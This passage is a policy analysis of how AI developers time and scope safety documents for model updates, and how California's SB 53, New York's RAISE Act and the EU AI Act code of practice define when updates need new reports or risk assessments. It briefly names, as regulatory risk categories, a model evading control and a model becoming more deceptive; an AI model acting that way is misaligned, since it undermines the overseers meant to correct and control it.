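
- They wanted the company to define "deployment" as the point when the public can use a model. In its framework of April 2026, Google DeepMind defines an external deployment as a release to anyone outside Google, which clearly includes a public "experimental" model.
- They wanted a timeline for publishing safety reports on all future models. The framework still doesn't contain one.
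- They wanted Google DeepMind to name each model's outside testers and give the dates of their tests. When the company published its Gemini 3 documents, Zvi Mowshowitz still found it disappointing how little it disclosed about them. He suggested that known testers could confirm the basic facts on release day and publish their detailed findings later.

The new definition may not be a response to the letter. It also sets when Google DeepMind must test a model but not when it must publish the results, so the company could release another "experimental" model without a model card and still comply with its framework.

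### GPT-4.1

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 for developers on 14 April 2025 and decided not to publish a system card. The next day it promised to publish its findings with every frontier model release. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) quotes OpenAI spokesperson Shaokyi Amdo as saying that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and therefore wouldn't get its own system card.

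OpenAI argued that its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better than GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. In May it added that GPT-4.1 brought no new modalities or ways of interacting with a model, according to the TechCrunch article *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*. The risk argument is sound, since a weaker model adds little danger once a stronger one is public.

But OpenAI also called GPT-4.1 its "smartest non-reasoning model", and had said at launch that it beat some existing OpenAI models, particularly at programming. Whether GPT-4.1 counted as a frontier model depended on which of its other models OpenAI chose to compare it with.

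o3's greater capability was irrelevant to businesses moving to GPT-4.1 from GPT-4o, the model OpenAI kept comparing GPT-4.1 with. Jurinčić, an outside tester whose team at the security firm SplxAI examined GPT-4.1, expected many businesses to make that move. His team needed four to five hours to write a prompt that worked well with the new model. He thought that less technical organisations would just reuse their old prompts, which could create new vulnerabilities, CyberScoop reported.

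Miranda Bogen, director of the AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, criticised companies for using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish evaluations of powerful recent models. She concluded that "voluntary commitments only go so far" (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*).

OpenAI held to its decision in May, when it released GPT-4.1 to paying ChatGPT users and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini to all users. At about the same time, it opened a Safety Evaluations Hub and committed to publishing its internal safety results more often, according to TechCrunch. The hub makes it easier to compare models over time, but OpenAI didn't tie its updates to release dates, so safety results could still appear after a model is released.

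OpenAI could have dealt with most of the criticism in a paragraph. It had already tested the early version of o3 used in deep research and rated it Medium. If GPT-4.1 was weaker than that model on dangerous tasks, OpenAI could have said so and published the scores. If it hadn't run those tests on GPT-4.1, readers had good reason to want to know.

Eight months later, in its December 2025 *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, Google DeepMind said that it could rely on Gemini 3 Pro's test results because Gemini 3 Flash is less capable. OpenAI had used nearly the same reasoning for GPT-4.1, but Google DeepMind put it in a safety document and identified the results it was relying on.

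### Later cases

#### Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro

Google DeepMind's practice was much better by November 2025. That month, it published both the model card for Gemini 3 Pro and a separate document on severe risks, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The model was still officially a preview, so Google DeepMind no longer waited for general availability to publish its most detailed results.

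Google DeepMind published less about Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. The model had its own full assessment, but the company reported the results in a short table at the end of the model card and referred readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report for details. The company says on its safety page that full results are in its safety reports and summaries are in its model cards. In late July 2026 the only report on that page was the one for Gemini 3 Pro, so readers had only a summary of the Gemini 3.1 Pro assessment.

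#### Gemini 3.5 Flash

Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May 2026, as Roboflow's *Gemini 3.5 Flash for Vision* (2026) confirms. Handy AI's newsletter *Model Drop* claimed that Google hadn't published a safety card for it. This appears to be wrong, or at least to have gone out of date within hours, because Google DeepMind dates the card 19 May.

The stronger criticism is that the card was too thin. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) is seven pages long and mostly refers to other cards. For the severe risks, it refers readers to the Gemini 3.1 Pro card, which refers them to the Gemini 3 Pro report from November 2025. A reader looking for details of how Google DeepMind tested for weapons risks therefore ends up with a six-month-old document about a model two releases back.

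The chain of references gets longer with each update. In August, Google DeepMind referred readers of the Gemini 3.7 Flash card to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for more on the model's known limitations. That card refers to the one for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which refers to the one for Gemini 3 Flash. This avoids repetition, but each card describes a different model, so readers have to work out which statements still apply.

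The Gemini 3.5 series may never get a full safety report. Engadget's *Google says Gemini 3.5 Flash rivals 'large flagship models'* (2026) reported that Google planned to release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June, which would have been a natural occasion for one. In November, the company's list of model cards still did not include Gemini 3.5 Pro. Google DeepMind did write a framework report for Gemini 3.7 Flash in August. That report is more useful to customers than a late report on the model's predecessor would be, because it describes a newer and stronger model.

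#### Cards without a first publication date

Google DeepMind's list of model cards shows only the date of each card's latest update, which makes it harder than necessary to check whether the cards came out on time. The list dates the Gemini 4 Argon card 13 October 2026 and the Gemini 2.5 Flash card 26 September 2025, but readers can't tell from it whether the company published these cards at launch and revised them later or published them late. Google DeepMind could fix this by adding each card's first publication date and a note of what changed.

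#### OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

OpenAI now writes system cards for models that aren't its most capable. The short *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (4 May 2026), on the company's fast chat model, covers disallowed content, jailbreaks, health questions and other subjects. By the reasoning OpenAI applied to GPT-4.1, a model like this wouldn't have needed a card.

Anthropic's documents have generally been on time. Its system card for Mythos 5.2 is dated 9 November 2026, the day the model launched. Its sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 came out five days after the model, a short delay for a document of that kind, although people were already using the model. Outside the three companies, xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) was last updated on 20 August.

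### How labels take a release outside a promise

In most of these disputes, the company could argue that it hadn't broken its promise because the promise didn't cover that category of release. The company had chosen the category itself, so this is self-certification applied to publishing, and it requires no test results.

Of the release labels, "experimental" and "preview" changed least about what users could do. They mean that a model may change or disappear, so it would be unwise to build a business on it. They have no bearing on risk, because people can misuse a model before it is withdrawn. If a company waits until a model leaves the experimental stage to write its card, a model that never leaves that stage gets no card. Google DeepMind notes that it released Gemini 2.0 Pro only as an experimental model, and its list of model cards has no entry for that model.

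The term "generally available" has a similar effect on the longer reports. Google promised to publish the Gemini 2.5 technical report after the series became generally available, which happened three months after the first public release. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (August 2025) describes the technical report as covering the generally available models in the series. A version that Google offers only to some subscribers might therefore get a card but no place in the fuller report, even if it is the most capable version.

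"Not a frontier model" is a better label because it concerns capability, but whether it applies depends on the model used for comparison. A small update to the leading model is a frontier release, while a large improvement to the second-best model may not be, even though that model may have far more users. A company with several model lines can nearly always find another of its models that outperforms the new release on something.

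"Once per model family" is the label most relevant to minor updates, because it exempts everything after the first release in a family. Fortune reported in April 2025 that Bankston worried Google would stop publishing separate results for fine-tuned versions, such as those for coding or cybersecurity. He thought this could be dangerous because fine-tuning can markedly change a model's behaviour. His fear has proved partly right. Google DeepMind has published cards for most of its later variants, including a version of Gemini 2.5 that operates a computer, but its list had no separate entry for Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, the kind of version he was worried about.

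OpenAI's description of o3-pro as the same underlying model as o3 was another label that avoided a new document.

A company could keep all these labels and still close the gap by promising to publish a safety document whenever people outside the company and its testers can use a new version. The document could be very short for a small change, so the label would affect only its length.

### The companies' best replies

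#### Testing can finish before the document does

OpenAI and Google both said that they had completed their tests before the releases in question. This is plausible, and if a company has the results and acts on them, a late card doesn't make the model any more dangerous on launch day. A good card also takes time to write, because staff have to check the figures, remove details that could help an attacker and agree on wording with outside testers. A rushed card could contain mistakes, and holding back a finished model for three weeks to edit a document makes customers wait.

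But this reply explains only why the full card might be late. Somebody at the company must have seen the main results to approve a release, so the company could publish a one-page summary on release day. For deep research, four ratings and a sentence on when the tests took place would have answered Brundage's complaint.

A late document is also weaker evidence that the developer ran its tests before release. Readers in April 2025 had to trust Google that it had, and the results they later saw might have come from tests on another checkpoint or from work done after the launch. A summary published on release day would show that the company had reached its conclusions by then, though not that they were correct.

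The delay may also be longer than it looks, because outsiders need time to read the card and respond. If the card comes out three weeks after the model and an expert needs another week to find a flaw, the company has already had a month to sign up customers, who may be reluctant to give up the model.

#### Short addenda can suit small changes

A fifty-page card for each update would waste its writers' time and hide the few sentences that matter. OpenAI's separate update document for the August 2026 versions of GPT-5.6 is about right for a change of that size.

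A short document can contain real evidence. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports its results on severe risks in about two pages, with an entry for each of five areas. For machine-learning research, it gives an average score of 1.27 on the RE-Bench test, on a scale adjusted to human performance, compared with 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. Readers can see how much the model improved and that the company still placed it below its alert threshold.

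The cards for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash contain less evidence. Google DeepMind doesn't give the scores from its additional cyber tests on Gemini 3.5 Flash. Readers need those scores most, because the company relied on the model being no better than Gemini 3.1 Pro in the areas that matter. A good addendum can include such figures and little else.

#### The promises never set a deadline

Google can fairly say that the joint pledges didn't require a report on release day. Nolan and Kahn also report that the Seoul commitments let companies share sensitive details privately with their home governments, so a government may have had information even when the public had none.

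This is a good defence against the charge of breaking a rule, but it does little to show that Google met the purpose of the pledges, which companies made so that outsiders wouldn't have to take safety on trust. If a report can arrive at any time, a company can always say it is on the way, as Google did for two weeks in April 2025.

### The cases compared

The table lists the releases whose dates are clear enough to compare. For each, it gives the date of the first safety document or, if a particular report is in dispute, the date of that report.

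| Release | Released | Safety document | Days between | Company's reason | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research (OpenAI) | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 | Tests finished before launch | Full system card when access widened |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 | Tests finished before launch; report "forthcoming" | Six-page card, then a technical report in late June |
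| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | None | – | "Not a frontier model" | No card; a public hub for safety results from May |
| o3-pro (OpenAI) | June 2025 | None of its own | – | Same underlying model as o3 | OpenAI pointed readers to the o3 card |
| Claude Opus 4.6, sabotage report (Anthropic) | 5 February 2026 | 10 February 2026 | 5 | – | Report published, though the framework didn't strictly require it |
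| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 19 May 2026 | 19 May 2026 | 0 | No material gain over Gemini 3.1 Pro on severe risks | Short card; no full report on the safety page in late July |

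## When United States state laws treat a model as substantially modified

Since 1 January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has set a legal deadline for the safety document, which the companies' own promises never did. A developer must publish a report before or when it releases a new frontier model. For updates, the duty applies only to a "substantially modified" version of an existing model. The act doesn't define that phrase, and each large developer has to explain in its own framework how it applies it. New York's RAISE Act will introduce nearly the same rule on 1 January 2027.

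### Which releases California covers

SB 53 was California's second attempt at such a law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, and then convened a working group to develop a new approach, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure.

California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, applies to developers who have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later training counts towards this threshold, so an update can bring a model within the law. For example, if a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for the original training run and another 3 × 10^25 for later rounds of reinforcement learning, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model, even if each round was small.

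The act is less clear about distilled models. It counts the computing used for the original training run and for any later training that the developer applies to "a preceding foundation model". If a distilled model has its own original run, the act doesn't expressly add the computing used for the larger model. A very capable distilled model could therefore fall outside the act.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with facts such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer, with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and other steps it took under its framework. It can put all of this in a system card. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion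 in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, a model committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

Under the act, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. A release counts even if it is labelled "experimental" or limited to a few customers, so a release only to verified organisations, like that of Anthropic's Mythos models, would normally count. The act exempts access whose primary purpose is developing or evaluating the model, which covers ordinary outside testing. Google DeepMind's exemption for low-risk deployments depends instead on how small and private the release is.

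Some of the 2025 disputes would have gone differently under this rule. If Gemini 2.5 Pro and the early o3 inside deep research were above the compute threshold, Google and OpenAI would have had to publish on release day instead of about three weeks later. OpenAI's claim that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because other models performed better would have been irrelevant, since California's rule depends on computing power regardless of how a model ranks. OpenAI would have needed to show that GPT-4.1 fell below the threshold.

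### Who defines "substantially modified"

SB 53 requires each large developer to describe in its safety framework how it determines when its models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". The law gives no examples or minimum standard. *California governor signs landmark AI safety legislation* (2025), a summary on the legal blog Inside Global Tech, also describes the developer as defining the phrase in its framework. Each developer therefore sets its own threshold for the statutory trigger, so self-certification of minor updates now has a basis in law.

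This fits badly with the California Legislature's finding that the public needs "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". SB 53's legislative digest mentions an existing California law that covers a "substantial modification" to a generative AI system, but SB 53 doesn't borrow a meaning from that law.

Still, legislators would have struggled to write a good definition. All three companies have dropped their own numerical triggers, and a number in a statute is much harder to replace. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) praises the act for preserving flexibility in how developers implement their safety measures.

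The Legislature could have kept that flexibility and given an agency the power to tighten the definition later. Instead, the Department of Technology will review three other definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and can only recommend changes. Among other things, it must consider whether people other than the developer can verify that the law covers a model. "Substantially modified" isn't one of the three definitions, although outsiders would struggle to verify whether a model fits that description.

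Smaller frontier developers must also publish a basic report for a substantially modified model, but they don't have to write a framework, so "substantially modified" may have no definition for their models.

The act also leaves "new" undefined. The state could argue that Claude Opus 5.5 was a new frontier model instead of a modified version of Opus 5, in which case Anthropic's threshold for modifications wouldn't matter. Courts must interpret the act liberally in line with its purposes, which include transparency, so the argument has some force. But if every renamed version were new, the words about modification would cover little more than updates released under an old name, so a court might prefer a narrower reading of "new".

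It's also unclear whether a change to how a model is used or run, rather than to the model itself, counts. The act's compute rule groups fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with "other material modifications", which suggests that modifying a model means training it further. On that reading, a developer wouldn't have to produce a report for letting an existing model operate a user's computer, or for a release like o3-pro. OpenAI's voluntary rule on deployment conditions is better here because it can cover both.

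### What California can still enforce

The Attorney General can sue a large developer that fails to publish a required document, fails to report a critical safety incident, doesn't follow its own framework, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance. The penalty depends on severity and can't exceed $1 million per violation. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for staff at AI companies, concludes that the commitments in a developer's framework are legally binding.

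In a dispute over an update, the state's chances depend heavily on how the developer wrote its threshold:

- If the framework contains no explanation of how the developer identifies substantial modifications, the Attorney General can challenge the framework itself without proving anything about a particular update.
- If the framework sets the threshold at a 4x gain in effective compute, and the developer releases a version with a 5x gain but no report, the state can point to both a missing report and a broken framework.
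- If the threshold is a "significant" gain, the state probably has to show that the developer never made the judgment or didn't honestly apply its own words. A careless judgment would be harder to challenge, and an honest but mistaken one might be legal.
- If the developer loosens its threshold, it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days. It might therefore apply the looser test to a release before the public has seen it.

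The act therefore gives developers a reason to be vague, because a company that commits to a number takes on a legal risk that a company using a qualitative term largely avoids. The Legislature could have reduced this problem by requiring developers to keep a record of each determination. The act requires them to keep unredacted copies of redacted documents for five years, but it doesn't require them to record a decision that no document was due.

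The act excuses a developer's false statements if they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. It doesn't excuse a missing report, though an honest mistake might reduce the penalty.

The maximum penalty is only 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, and a much smaller share for the largest developers. Fines for several violations could add up, and a public finding that a company broke its own safety rules might hurt it more than the fine. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller one that failed to publish its basic report would not face this fine.

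The state would also have to find out about the update. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. This criticism is strong for minor updates, because a developer that decides it need not report may publish nothing for the state to question.

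Employees are probably the best source. The act protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a suspected violation to the Attorney General. They need only "reasonable cause" to believe it happened. Kodama and Chen add that another California law protects all employees based in the state who report suspected violations, which could include breaches of a developer's published safety policy.

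A large developer must also give these risk staff an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to each person who uses it, and share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. In this respect the act goes further than the voluntary frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But an engineer who simply disagrees with a judgment about a model update is in a weaker position. Unless she believes the update creates a specific and substantial danger, she needs reason to think the company broke the act, and a poor decision under a vague test may not break it.

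Some duties apply whether or not the developer considers an update substantial. If an update to a frontier model leads to a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, the developer must report it to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

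Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. If a developer assesses an updated model that only its staff use, the state should hear about it even though the public doesn't. The duty covers only assessments that the developer has made, so the state might not hear about an update that the developer decided not to assess.

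### How the companies answer the question

#### Anthropic

In December 2025, Anthropic announced a separate document for the law, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic says the Responsible Scaling Policy remains its voluntary safety policy. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage and loss of control, and includes a tiered system for evaluating capabilities. The announcement doesn't explain how Anthropic decides when an update is a substantial modification. Anthropic's proposal for a federal law would have developers update system cards "if models are substantially modified", but it doesn't define the phrase either.

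Because of the split, breaching the voluntary policy's off-cycle rule wouldn't automatically breach the act. The state could argue that the policy is also a "frontier AI framework", because the act defines that term as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. But Anthropic reserves "catastrophic risk" in the policy for the most severe harms, such as existential threats, and says it isn't adopting any statutory definition. Anthropic's statements in the policy could still matter, since the ban on misleading statements covers a developer's claims about how it manages catastrophic risk.

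The compliance framework covers cyberattacks, so it might apply to an update that mainly improved a model's hacking ability, which the off-cycle rule could miss. Whether such an update would count as a substantial modification depends on how Anthropic defines the term.

Anthropic argued that the law would stop companies from quietly abandoning their transparency practices, which is fair for practices within a company's legal framework. Two months later, Anthropic removed the numerical triggers from its voluntary policy. It did so publicly rather than quietly, but the law didn't prevent the change and probably had no bearing on it.

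#### Google DeepMind

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework uses almost the same phrase as the law. If a later version of a model shows a material gain, and that gain could undermine the case for accepting the risk, Google DeepMind determines "whether a substantial modification has been made" and whether to run another full assessment. The passage doesn't mention California, but if Google relies on this wording there, the same two-part test would decide both whether it repeats the assessment and whether it must publish a report.

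Using one test for both decisions isn't ideal, because customers could still use a short report on what changed even when a company has good reason to skip an expensive assessment. Google DeepMind publishes model cards for such versions, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, which is more than its test would require on this reading.

The sentence is also ambiguous because "if" may apply only to the new assessment, which would leave "substantial modification" without a test. Google DeepMind could fix this by splitting the sentence in two.

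#### OpenAI

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which the company names as the framework California requires, doesn't use the phrase "substantially modified". In the nearest passage, OpenAI says it will update a model's safety report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks has been materially undermined. Its examples include further post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities, and new uses or integrations that materially increase risk.

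Unlike the Preparedness Framework's wording on incremental updates, this test clearly covers planned gains. It could also cover a new tool attached to an unchanged model, which the California act may not cover.

However, OpenAI limits the passage to models subject to the European Union's AI Act. This may not matter much in practice. Kodama and Chen put the European threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's, so a model that California covers will normally be covered in Europe too if OpenAI releases it there. But California requires developers to describe how they decide when disclosures are due under California law, and readers have to infer OpenAI's approach from a rule written for the AI Act.

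OpenAI may also have promised California more testing than it intended. It applies the document to frontier models as California defines them, and writes that models in scope "undergo a suite of scalable evaluations" before deployment. A retrained frontier model is still a frontier model, so the document, read literally, requires these evaluations for every retrained version OpenAI releases, including those that the Preparedness Framework ordinarily excuses from additional safety measures. Skipping them could be a violation. OpenAI probably doesn't read its promise this way, because it also writes that it "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations, for example when it releases an updated model.

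#### A more precise alternative

Developers could be much more specific. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws partly on SB 53, describes a hypothetical developer that promises to run lighter tests at each doubling of effective compute, after each post-training phase and before giving the model new tools. The developer would run its full assessment before release and whenever the model's capabilities materially changed, and at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions.

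METR cautions that the draft doesn't represent its recommendations and may not fully comply with the law. But it makes clear when a test is due, which is hard to tell from the companies' own wording. The trigger after each post-training phase is especially useful because staff can't avoid it by judging the training unimportant. A full assessment would still depend on what the developer considers material.

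### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, with amendments that brought it close to SB 53, according to *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026). The two laws share the compute threshold, the revenue threshold and the transparency report. Gluck describes their framework requirements as largely identical, so New York also appears to let developers decide what counts as a substantial modification.

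The sources disagree slightly about how much detail New York expects in a framework. Kodama and Chen say New York requires more detail than California. Gluck notes that a developer must describe how it "handles" each subject in New York and how it "approaches" it in California, but thinks the difference may not be substantive. If New York does expect more, a general statement that the developer uses its judgment might not be enough.

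| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations | The same, if developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York |
| Who decides what "substantially modified" means | The developer | Apparently the developer, subject to any state rule |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
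| Court orders against the developer | Not in the penalty provision | Available |
| Deadline for reporting most critical safety incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No |

The most important difference for updates is that New York gives its regulators direct power to make rules. The Department of Financial Services, which will run the scheme, might be able to define "substantially modified", perhaps by requiring a report whenever a model's gains since its last report exceed a set amount. Developers usually offer the same model across the country, so such a rule could in practice set the standard well beyond New York. The rule could also become outdated, as the companies' own numerical triggers did, but a regulator can revise a rule more easily than a legislature can amend a statute.

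New York's courts can also issue orders, and an order to publish a missing report would be more useful to the public than a fine, especially while people are still using the model. The higher penalty for later violations suits cases where a company keeps releasing updates without reports.

New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement, which they must renew every two years and whenever its contents materially change. The statement covers the company's ownership, addresses and contacts, so a model update wouldn't normally require a new one.

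### A point release under both laws

Suppose a developer with $5 billion in annual revenue sells a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. In March 2027, after another 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, it releases an improved version to customers in both states. The model's score on the developer's main hacking test has risen from 30% to 44%, and the developer regards 50% as a sign of danger. The developer's framework defines a substantial modification as a material gain that could undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks.

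1. Both laws cover the version, because its total training compute is now 3.2 × 10^26 operations and the developer has released it to customers.
2. Staff agree that the gain is material. They decide that a model below 50% is still safe enough, so by the company's definition the version isn't substantially modified. They publish nothing.
3. A researcher notices the improvement and complains to California's Attorney General. If staff reached their conclusion honestly, the state would have a weak case. If nobody compared the two versions, the developer has probably failed to follow its framework and could face a penalty of up to $1 million.
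4. New York's Attorney General would have the same difficulty, unless the Department of Financial Services had made a rule that settled the question. If the rule treated a 10-point rise on such a test as substantial, the developer would owe a report whatever its staff thought, and a court could order it to publish one.
5. The next version scores 49%, and the developer again publishes nothing. If that also broke both laws, it could owe up to another $1 million in California and up to $3 million in New York.

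The result in step 2 depends on the developer's wording. Under OpenAI's test for updating its European reports, a 14-point rise after further post-training could well be a material change in capability. METR's draft would require at least a round of lighter tests at the end of the post-training phase. A threshold based on raw training compute would miss the update, because total compute rose by only about 7%. If the framework had set a 10-point limit on the hacking test, the report would be due in both states, and the Attorneys General could prove the violation from the developer's own scores.

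## When European Union law requires a new risk assessment

European Union law gives developers less discretion than California's act does. A company that sells one of the most capable models in Europe must keep assessing the model's severe risks for as long as the model exists, so the duty covers every update, even minor ones. Most of the detail is in a code of practice that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. Under the code, a developer must complete a new full assessment before it releases a change that materially undermines its reasons for accepting the model's risks. The developer decides whether a change does that, but it must explain the decision in a report to a regulator.

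### "Substantial modification" is a rule for AI systems

The EU's AI Act also uses the phrase "substantial modification", but mainly for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. The Act distinguishes AI systems, which are products that companies build on models, from the models themselves, and it doesn't use the phrase to decide when a developer must reassess a model like Claude or Gemini. The provider of a high-risk system must check it against the Act's requirements before selling it. A substantial modification is a later change that the provider didn't plan for in that check, and that either affects whether the system meets the requirements or changes its intended purpose.

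The details aren't settled, even for systems. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, legislators have moved the high-risk rules to fixed dates in late 2027 or 2028. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, is still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

If a recruitment company replaces the model in its screening software with a newer version, it may have to ask whether it has "substantially modified" the software. OpenAI or Anthropic, which supplied the model, has to answer a different question under different rules. Google DeepMind's use of the phrase for new versions of its models is therefore a poor guide to its European duties.

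Those duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

### When a changed model counts as new

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run. Any later development by the developer, or on its behalf, belongs to the same model, whether before or after release.

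The Commission would treat two Claude point releases as one model if they came from the same pre-training run, and as separate models if the later one had its own run, whatever Anthropic called them. Google DeepMind's framework makes nearly the same distinction.

In California, an update needs no report if the resulting model is neither new nor substantially modified. In Europe, showing that an update isn't a new model helps a developer much less, because its duties for the existing model continue. The Commission expects ongoing measures as well as more thorough ones, at regular intervals and before key decisions.

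The distinction still matters because a developer places a model on the market only once, when it first makes the model available, and only that release always requires a full assessment under the code. A later version requires one only if something else triggers it.

The Commission concedes that distillation, quantization and weight merging make it hard to distinguish one model from another. It therefore reads "model" broadly, which suggests that a distilled version may count as the same model as its parent. A developer could still argue otherwise if the distilled version had its own pre-training run.

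As in California, later training counts towards the threshold, so an update can bring a model under the systemic-risk rules for the first time. The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks. It can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced and so shouldn't fall under these rules. If the Commission agrees, the developer must notify it again when the facts behind that decision change substantially, as they would if an update made the model much more capable.

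The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a developer that ignored them would take a considerable risk.

### The one-third rule for other people's models

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. If the company can't find out how much computing the original took, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

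A company that passes the limit for an ordinary model has to document only its own modification. If it modifies a model with systemic risk, it must meet all the systemic-risk duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* said businesses making only a small modification should not be "unduly burdened".

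A developer can't use this rule to excuse its own updates. The guidelines say that different considerations apply when another actor modifies a model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) treats the threshold as one for downstream companies, and Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) concludes that the original developer's later work doesn't create a new model. So a developer that updates its model using 5% of the original computing power still has to consider whether its risk assessment holds.

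A third would also be a very poor threshold for this purpose, because the rule measures raw computing, which is a weak indicator of post-training gains. The rule makes some sense as a way to spare small companies from duties they couldn't meet, but a small company could then make a dangerous modification and may have no duties as a developer.

The distinction between developers and modifiers could lead to different deadlines for the same change to an older model. Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have longer to comply with the Act. Clifford Chance thinks that a third party that significantly changed such a model after that date would have to comply for its modified version. The original developer could make the same change and argue that the later deadline still applied because it was the same model. This matters less as companies retire those models.

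### The code's test for updates

The detailed rules for updates are in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. Signing the code is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that companies can use it to show compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). xAI has signed only the safety chapter. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, has the same legal duties but must show compliance another way.

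Under the code, a developer gives the AI Office a Model Report when it releases a model. The report must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. It must also list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The developer must update the report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has materially undermined the justification. The code gives five examples:

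- One of the conditions listed in the report has come about.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or means of acting have changed materially or will do so, for example through further post-training, new tools or more computing when it answers.
- People are using the model differently, or developers are building it into different systems, and the change is material.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
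- New evidence or better test methods suggest that the original assessment was materially wrong.

This list covers several cases that the companies' own frameworks can miss. Because it includes changes in behaviour, it would cover a model that had become more deceptive without becoming more capable. It would also cover a new tool attached to unchanged weights. Under the last example, a developer may need a new assessment even though it hasn't changed the model.

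The baseline is also well chosen. Staff compare an update with the written justification rather than the previous release, so small gains add up until the justification no longer holds. They can rewrite the justification only after another full assessment. This baseline is close to the fixed one that Anthropic used under version 2 of its policy and has since dropped.

The developer must also look for grounds for a new assessment by running lighter tests, such as automated ones, at "appropriate trigger points", which it can define by time, training compute, stage of development, user access or new tools. Its framework must describe and justify those points. This requirement avoids the circularity in OpenAI's rule on incremental updates.

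The developer still chooses the trigger points, and the code doesn't define "materially". A developer could choose trigger points that come too rarely or write a justification so vague that no update would undermine it. The AI Office receives both documents and could challenge either, but it doesn't have to approve them before a release.

To update a Model Report, the developer must repeat the full process of identifying the systemic risks, analysing them and deciding whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it must add safeguards and repeat the process. It can reuse any parts of the earlier assessment that are still appropriate. The code names four risks that every developer must consider: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Manipulation isn't a tracked category in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so an update that mainly made a model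 more persuasive might need a new assessment in Europe but not under that framework.

### Time limits and the six-month update

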